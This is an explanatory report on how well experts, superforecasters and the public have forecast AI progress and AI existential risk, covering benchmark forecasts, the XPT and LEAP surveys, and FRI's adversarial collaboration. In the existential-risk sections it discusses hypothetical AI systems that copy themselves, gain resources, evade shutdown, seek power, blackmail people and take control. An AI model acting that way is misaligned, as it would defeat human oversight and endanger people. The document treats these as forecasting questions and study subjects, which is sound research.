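| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
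| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiastic amateurs and junior professionals forecast the benchmarks well. Two of their five forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Their worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend and others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because they might make a model look dangerous.

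Respondents did worse on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. Epoch AI calculated that even with an up-to-date starting figure, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents may find benchmarks easier to forecast than sales because benchmark results are published more steadily than sales data.

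The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had correctly thought that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, but they underestimated how much it could help people with little training.

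Biologists and superforecasters made a similar mistake in a study that FRI published in 2025 on how language models might increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic. FRI asked them when a model would match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but tests with SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done it. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help. The experts in the study knew about pathogens and laboratories, but the answer depended on how fast language models would improve, which was not their field.

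### Scoring the LEAP panel in late 2026

FRI built LEAP to track how individuals' views change over time. FRI sends a largely stable panel a new set of questions about once a month, and can repeat a question to see whether panelists have changed their minds. Some sets have focused on a theme, such as robotics, security or the automation of AI research.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October, compares forecasts from the LEAP panel and other predictions with what happened. Todd reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, by a small margin. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, a few months after publishing an article arguing that there was a significant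 chance of AGI by 2030.

| Question | Typical panel forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) by end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
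| Share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | Not directly comparable | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LEAP panel's FrontierMath forecasts compare especially poorly with those of AI Digest's volunteer respondents. The volunteers forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, the panelists gave lower figures for the end of 2026. The volunteers had no better credentials, but many of them followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly.

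Todd gives two reasons for having guessed too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, but a score growing at a steady rate doubles from 2% to 4% in the same time as from 10% to 20%. Both errors are easy for a knowledgeable person to make, and Todd reports forecasting more accurately after correcting them.

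Hardly anyone foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%.

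In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. The median researcher's forecast, made less than two years earlier, was wrong by almost three decades, even though many AI researchers have strong training in mathematics.

Todd's comparison is useful but not neutral. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, had already argued publicly for fast progress, and mostly compared central estimates with outcomes instead of applying a scoring rule to full distributions. The timing also favored Todd's conclusion, because by October 2026 record scores had already shown which year-end forecasts were too low, but some forecasts that were too high could not be proved wrong until the year ended.

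The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too large for this bias to explain. It matters more for revenue, where Todd had forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks this may be too high. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### The superforecasters catch up

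In the summer of 2025, LEAP panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. FRI asked again in April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved.

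Experts and superforecasters now have similar timelines for AGI too. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does arrive, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. That difference is small compared with the 26 years covered by the median expert's middle 50% range, so the survey gives no strong reason to call either group more optimistic about AGI.

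The definition of AGI and the forecasting method matter much more than the choice between AI experts and superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, and that Metaculus users' estimates for two definitions of AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. Anyone planning around a date should therefore first check how each source defines AGI.

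The two groups' forecasts about software will provide a clearer test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's measure of this task length had already passed three hours that spring, and Todd thinks it is on track to resix by the end of the year. If it doubles in about eight months and continues at that pace, it will pass eight hours in the first half of 2027. The superforecasters' median would then be closer than the experts', though both would be too late.

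This reversal counts against concluding from the XPT that AI experts simply understand AI progress better. Superforecasters' main skill is supposed to be updating on new evidence, and they saw a great deal of it between 2022 and 2026. They may have learned how to forecast this field, or they may just have raised their estimates after repeated surprises. FRI's current questions will help to distinguish these explanations only if the pace of progress changes.

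### How much is the experts' lead worth?

On the XPT's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave them. Multiplying these ratios gives a rough measure of the evidence. If the questions were independent, the results would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence.

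The questions were far from independent. The same improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and helped AI systems win gold at the Olympiad. If the four outcomes count as one surprise, the evidence is closer to the typical ratio on a single question, about 2.8 to 1, which would justify only a modest preference for the experts. The right ratio probably lies between that and the one that treats the questions as independent, but too few questions have resolved to say where.

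Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. They add that models often get nearly everything right on leading benchmarks within two years, after which the benchmarks stop measuring progress. AI forecasters therefore have trouble building a long record on one measure, unlike weather forecasters, who can do so with rain.

The results also don't show whether the experts' higher forecasts came from knowledge of AI or from general optimism about technology. If a superforecaster who knew nothing about AI had tripled the group's odds on each of the four questions, the forecasts would have been 23.5%, 18.9%, 43% and 6.6%. They would have averaged 23%, almost the same as the experts' 24.6%. The experts may have had good reasons for their forecasts, but this adjustment would have produced nearly the same score.

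This habit does not always improve forecasts. It would have made the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture worse, as it did for the climate experts, and it led the AI Digest respondents to overestimate public concern. It also doesn't seem to explain who did best in that survey, where respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, although the difference could be chance.

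The answer also depends on who counts as an expert. The XPT's experts beat the superforecasters on AI, but the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers missed the mathematical breakthroughs by decades, and biologists misjudged how soon AI would match virologists. Researchers can work on one part of machine learning without following progress across the whole field. Todd also mentions Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. But when thousands of people make public predictions, some will be right by chance, so one success is weak evidence that a person's next prediction will be right.

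### A million forecasts, but few answers about AI

AI questions are scarce, but a much larger data set covers forecasts in twelve subject areas. In October 2026, researchers led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a study in PNAS of 1,014,122 forecasts from the real-money prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold, and Metaculus. The forecasts span a decade and cover periods ranging from hours to years. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events that the platforms called p% likely happened about p% of the time.

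The study does not compare experts with superforecasters, because each platform's forecasts combine the views of whoever chose to take part. It covers technology, but neither the abstract nor the press coverage gives a separate result for AI. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms, on average, overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events related to elections.

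This finding may be compatible with the repeated underestimates of AI benchmarks, because the two kinds of question may differ. Many technology questions ask whether a company will launch a product or reach a target by a deadline, and delays are common. Benchmark questions ask how high the best score will go, and it can rise whenever any laboratory in the world succeeds. A forecaster who raised every probability about AI to correct for past underestimates could therefore do better on benchmarks and worse on product launches. The study also found that the platforms were well calibrated overall, but this does not guarantee good calibration on a subject that may supply only a small part of the data.

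Some of the XPT's forecasts for 2030 will test the two groups on broader questions. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If it happens, the experts' log score will be better by 2.2, and if it does not, the superforecasters' will be better by only 0.08. Other questions concern research spending, the share of people in work and the size of the software industry. Enthusiasm about AI should be less of an advantage on these, because the economic effects of AI have so far appeared much more slowly than the gains on benchmarks.

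## Why have experts and superforecasters disagreed about existential risk from AI?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI, but the experts' estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was about eight times as high. Neither four months of debate nor a more intensive follow-up in 2023 changed either group's forecasts much. The follow-up suggests that both sides expect very capable AI this century. They disagree about what it will do, and about how much a theoretical argument should change a forecast of something that has never happened.

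### The 2022 estimates

The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the medians for AI. The table also shows the medians for extinction from nuclear war and from any cause. The any-cause figures come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of the tournament's organizers.

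| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The XPT's experts and superforecasters were much further apart on AI than on nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost the same for both risks. If they disagreed only because they held different beliefs about AI, a similar ratio should not appear for nuclear war. The experts seem to have been more willing than the superforecasters to expect human extinction from any source.

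Karger cautioned that the estimates look very large and that researchers don't yet know how best to elicit such forecasts. In a survey of the public for the same project, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities, but even a much weaker effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates.

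### Why the debate changed so little

Participants exchanged millions of words during the tournament, and several of them later tried to explain why so few minds had changed.

One explanation was fatigue, since superforecasters and experts had been forecasting for months by the time they met in mixed teams. By then, the organizers also no longer required them to post on the forum. Some participants blamed the written format. One had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A third, who spent a lot of time on a forum where most people take AI seriously, had been unprepared to meet intelligent people who thought the recent advances were mostly hype.

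Readers of the results added that many superforecasters might never have encountered the main arguments for AI risk, and that a few months of discussion alongside dozens of other questions was too little time to absorb them. Each of these explanations implies that a longer, better-organized conversation between well-chosen people would narrow the gap.

### A second attempt with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested that prediction in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open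 Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The groups also don't divide neatly by forecasting skill, since several concerned participants had strong public records on short-term questions.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

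| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Forecasts varied widely within each camp, which the medians don't show. By the end, the most worried skeptic's forecast was 2%, close to the 2.4% of the least worried member of the concerned group. The skeptics' highest and lowest forecasts differed by a factor of 20,000.

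The debate contributed little to the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the government and public response to AI, which had grown quickly after GPT-4's release that March. One lowered a forecast from 60% to 30% for this reason. Another moved some probability to futures in which AI takes control but does not promptly kill everyone. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

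### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the disagreement persisted. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments, and the project was designed to rule this out. The median skeptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most skeptics attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with a member of the other group, in which they summarized each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

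At the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics distrusted theories with no real-world evidence and thought killing everyone would be very hard. Skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of controlling AI systems, and the commercial pressure to be careless.

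The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out an important argument from that group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right, several of them unlikely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed this out. Repeating an opponent's separate points is also weak evidence that someone has seriously imagined the opponent is right. Still, the project removed most of the faults that XPT participants had complained about, and the medians barely moved, so fatigue and written threads can't explain much of the original gap.

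### Measuring a crux

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, some event by 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of the long-run risk. FRI collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk that each person's forecasts implied if it did not happen.

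A good crux needs both a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the forecast. The project measured this as the expected improvement in a person's logarithmic score on the long-run question. Suppose someone puts the risk at r and the chance of the event at p, and would move to a risk of s if it happened and t if it did not. The value of the information is

p × [s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))] + (1 − p) × [t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − r))].

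In the project's example, a person puts the risk at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The person would raise the estimate to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The formula gives this crux a value of 0.0104, about 2% of the maximum of 0.50, which would come from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That was typical of the best questions for the concerned group. Across participants' single best questions, Rosenberg and colleagues found a median gain of 5% of the maximum for the concerned and 10% for the skeptics.

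The table shows the median answers for some of the cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
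| The median XPT superforecaster puts the extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would not react at all if the safety researchers became less worried. The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters changing their minds, but much less than to safety researchers doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, so they were probably not planning to copy their peers.

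Several popular topics were not useful as cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their risk forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required safety tests before companies released AI systems.

The mathematics question has in effect been answered, because its list included the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI solved in 2026. The skeptics had considered such a breakthrough twice as likely as the concerned group had. Based on both groups' 2023 forecasts, the breakthrough should make the median concerned participant slightly less worried and barely change the skeptics' views, so a major advance in AI can leave the disagreement about risk largely unresolved.

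### Why the best crux would close only 5% of the gap

To find questions that would bring opponents together, the researchers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. They measured the disagreement between two people as

(a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b),

where a and b are their forecasts of the risk. This equals the sum of what each would gain in expected log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right.

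The best question for producing agreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. It was the strongest source of agreement for 49 of the 121 pairs. The typical pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases).

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
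|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a 22% chance by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the last two rows by 22% and 78% gives an expected disagreement of 1.07, about 5% below the present 1.13. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks by only about one.

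Blake's and Yael's forecasts move closer together only if evaluators do not find the dangerous abilities. In that case, which is more likely, Yael becomes slightly less worried. If evaluators do find them, both become more worried, but Yael's forecast rises much more and the gap widens.

A consistent forecaster also can't expect new evidence to move their forecast in one direction on average. Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability for the finding, average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation gives the finding a lower probability than Yael does. Similarly, a skeptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, because otherwise their present forecast should already be higher. One skeptic noticed this during a call. The skeptic had said there was about a 50% chance that events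 in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then wondered whether their current forecast was too low and were inclined to raise it tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%.

The answers to some questions would probably widen the disagreement. If the named safety researchers do not halve their estimates of the risk by 2030, a concerned participant would raise their own estimate from 30% to almost 34%, while a skeptic's would stay near zero.

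The answers behind these measurements are not very reliable. Participants spent at most ten minutes on most questions, and nobody knows whether people can accurately predict how they would react to future events. The concerned group expected new policies to change their forecasts only slightly, but some changed theirs substantially when governments began to pay attention to AI. One question asked about two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median answer was that these disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, it was that they would lower the risk to 17%, because the shock might lead governments to act. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of the weaker questions also depends largely on chance.

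Better questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions, using the same measure of value. But if any single question could bring the two sides together, they would probably already disagree less.

### The same dangers on a different schedule

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would do enormous damage within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a world in which the typical person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

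| When AI first does enormous damage | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never."

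Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after AI matches people at most mental work. They expected the last few percent of tasks to be hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. They thought an AI would need physical abilities to gain power over the physical world, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that society would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision. The concerned group replied that an AI could act through computer systems or through people it had paid or blackmailed, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up the research that makes better AI.

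Rosenberg and colleagues treat the similar thousand-year totals as substantial evidence that different expectations about timing explain much of the dispute. The totals deserve only limited weight, because no one has a record of forecasting over centuries, and people who give similar totals for a broad category can fear different outcomes. The groups gave similar chances that people would misuse AI to make life miserable, but the concerned group's median chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with about 0.02% for the skeptics.

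### Where the argument splits

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published an argument for AI risk that is broken into steps, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The first is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power (65%). The second is that people have strong incentives to build them (80%). The third is that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%). The fourth is that some deployed systems do seek power and cause enormous damage (65%). The fifth is that this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control (40%), and the last is that the result is an existential catastrophe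 (95%). The product of these probabilities is about 5%.

One skeptic in FRI's project had forecast 0.2%, but got a probability about a hundredth as large after working through Carlsmith's questions. The skeptic had been rounding up, partly because they disliked forecasting zero and partly because the date was so far away. In response, they halved their forecast to 0.1%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can produce very low numbers. Six steps at 40% each give 0.4%, and six at 20% each give 0.006%. The method is sound only if people judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who imagines a world in which AI has already sought power and caused a disaster should be more worried about the next step than someone who imagines the world of today. A person who judges the later steps from today's world will therefore get too low a product.

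The following table is a rough version of the same exercise, using the groups' medians on other questions. Its steps are simpler than Carlsmith's, and each probability is conditional on the steps above it.

| Step, by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build powerful AI and deploy it widely | 84% | 70% | 1.2 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years | 38% | 1.4% | 27 |
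| Humanity goes extinct or never recovers | 63% | 12% | 5 |
| All three | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

Each of these figures is the median on one question divided by the median on another, so it doesn't describe any actual person's view, and AI could in principle kill billions without being widely deployed. But the pattern is too strong to depend on these details. Almost none of the gap comes from disagreement about whether powerful AI will exist. Most of it comes from disagreement about whether such AI would kill people on a huge scale, and a smaller part from disagreement about whether any survivors could rebuild.

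This affects how much the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress should count against their forecasts of existential risk. They badly underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, but the skeptics in this project already expected powerful AI by 2100. Learning that it will arrive sooner doesn't change their main reason for optimism, which is that capable machines probably won't want to kill everyone and would struggle to do it if they did. Faster progress still matters somewhat, because it leaves society less time to prepare.

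### The skeptics' case

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the dispute reflects broader worldviews. Skeptics start from the historical record, in which humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and technologies have usually spread more slowly than their promoters expected. People have also often wrongly predicted that a new technology would transform or destroy society, as with the computer failures that many feared in 2000. Skeptics therefore think extinction within 77 years would require a long series of unusual events, each of which might not happen.

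Skeptics also doubted that AI would have a reason to attack. An AI could have many different goals, and they saw no evidence that most would call for killing people. They argued that violence and deception are risky and take resources, and that developers would probably notice a system that wasted effort on them. Because companies train AI on human writing, it may also absorb human values. If an AI did attack, skeptics thought some people in remote places would probably survive, and governments would respond to smaller disasters long before one that could kill everyone.

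The skeptics' most general objection is that the argument for existential risk is a chain of plausible steps about vague concepts such as intelligence, with no experiment to check any of them, and that this kind of reasoning has often failed. Blake said in a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory."

### The concerned group's case

The concerned participants thought that history has no close precedent for machines more capable than people. In their view, ordinary technologies are a poor guide because they do not make plans. If any precedent applies, they thought, it is the arrival of humans, who wiped out many large animals without hating them. Evidence about precedents can change forecasts on this side too, as when one concerned participant who had used human species as the comparison went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* had been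 less deadly to its relatives than they had thought.

They also argued that an AI does not need a hostile goal to be dangerous. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without the risk of being switched off, an idea called instrumental convergence. An AI might therefore treat people as a threat, or simply use up what they need to live. Giving a system limited goals may not prevent this, and someone will eventually build one with unlimited goals. AI companies have strong reasons to hurry, and researchers have tried for years to make AI reliably safe with limited success.

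The concerned group reversed the argument that extinction is unlikely because it requires a long chain of events. They argued that for humanity to survive, developers must solve a hard technical problem, competitors must restrain themselves, and governments must act in time. If survival takes five such successes and each is 80% likely, the chance of surviving is only 33%. If extinction takes five failures and each is 50% likely, the chance of extinction is only 3%. Both calculations are correct, but neither establishes which list describes the world. Someone with consistent beliefs would get the same chance of extinction from either list, so someone who gets very different answers has made a mistake.

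Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement debated what to infer from the skeptics' resistance. One argued that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because the historical record can't support their prediction, so their position may explain their preference for long arguments. Another replied that this does not make long arguments more reliable, and that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting records is strong evidence against it, especially when its supporters have a personal stake in the importance of their own work.

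The second reader is partly right, but the skeptics' records come from questions about the next year or two, on which a preference for slow change is usually right. The same preference would mislead them if AI really is an exception, and their records don't show how well they recognize exceptions. The concerned group's record is no better on this point, since no one has a track record of correctly forecasting the end of humanity. Neither side's general approach to evidence can therefore settle the disagreement, though both would change their views in response to events. Skeptics would become ten times as worried if they saw AI evade shutdown, and the concerned would worry considerably less if someone found a convincing way to make AI safe.

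### Does the gap persist?

By 2026 superforecasters thought at least one kind of harm from AI was more likely than experts did. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel that spring about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would be by 2035. They mostly expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

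Superforecasters also rated AI as more important in 2026 than in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their most common choice for the most likely outcome was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43% choosing the latter that year.

Neither change shows that superforecasters now expect extinction. The 2023 skeptics could already accept that AI would be powerful and would cause accidents while thinking extinction very unlikely. The closest comparison with 2022 would be the LEAP question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's summary of the survey gives the experts' medians but not the superforecasters', so it doesn't show whether the two groups have converged on this question.

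The experts' answers aren't directly comparable with those from 2022 either. LEAP and the XPT asked about a catastrophe of the same size, but LEAP asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, whereas the XPT asked for one overall forecast. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The median LEAP expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. A person with those two forecasts would have an overall forecast between them, and so below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave. The LEAP experts' forecast for the slow scenario is almost the same as the 2.13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave.

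The two studies also surveyed different experts. The XPT drew many of its specialists from circles already working on existential risk, while LEAP has a broader panel. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. LEAP's lower forecasts may therefore reflect the choice of experts more than any change of opinion since 2022. If so, the wider expert community may be closer in opinion to the superforecasters than to the XPT's specialists, which would make "experts" and "superforecasters" misleading names for the two sides.

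LEAP's panelists still disagreed about one of the questions that had divided people in 2023. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

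## Who should be in the group, and how many people does it need?

The choice of people usually matters more than their number. A few forecasters with good track records and different sources can be more accurate than hundreds of people who make the same mistakes. LEAP's experts gave lower estimates of AI risk than the XPT's specialists did, perhaps because LEAP recruited from a wider circle. Nobody has a track record in forecasting existential risk, and adding or removing a few like-minded people can halve or double the group's estimate.

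### Why a bigger panel soon stops helping

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but keeps the part that members share. Suppose that each member's error averages zero and has a variance of σ², and that any two members' errors have a correlation of r. The sum of n errors then has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², because it contains n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the panel's mean:

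σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but r does not. The table gives the remaining error variance as a share of a single member's.

| Correlation between members' errors | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.208 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.802 | 0.80 |

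If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts removes 45% of the error variance of a single forecast, and adding ninety more removes less than another 5%. However large the panel, its average will be no more accurate than that of two forecasters with independent errors.

People from different backgrounds help because their errors are less correlated. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.8 within each of two research communities and 0.2 between them. Averaging the forecasts of a hundred people from one community leaves 80.2% of a single member's error variance. Averaging the forecasts of two people, one from each community, leaves 60%, and averaging five from each leaves 52%.

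Adding an outsider can improve a group's average forecast more than adding a better-informed insider. If a typical member's error variance is 1, the average of ten people from one community might have an error variance of 0.82. Adding an eleventh member from the same community with half the usual error variance lowers this to 0.78. Adding an outsider with twice the usual error variance instead lowers it to 0.74.

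### How forecasters come to share errors

Many people who forecast AI timelines start from the same few documents. These include Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed for advanced AI by comparison with the brain, METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, and *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Reading these documents can make every member's forecast more accurate and still make the group's average less accurate.

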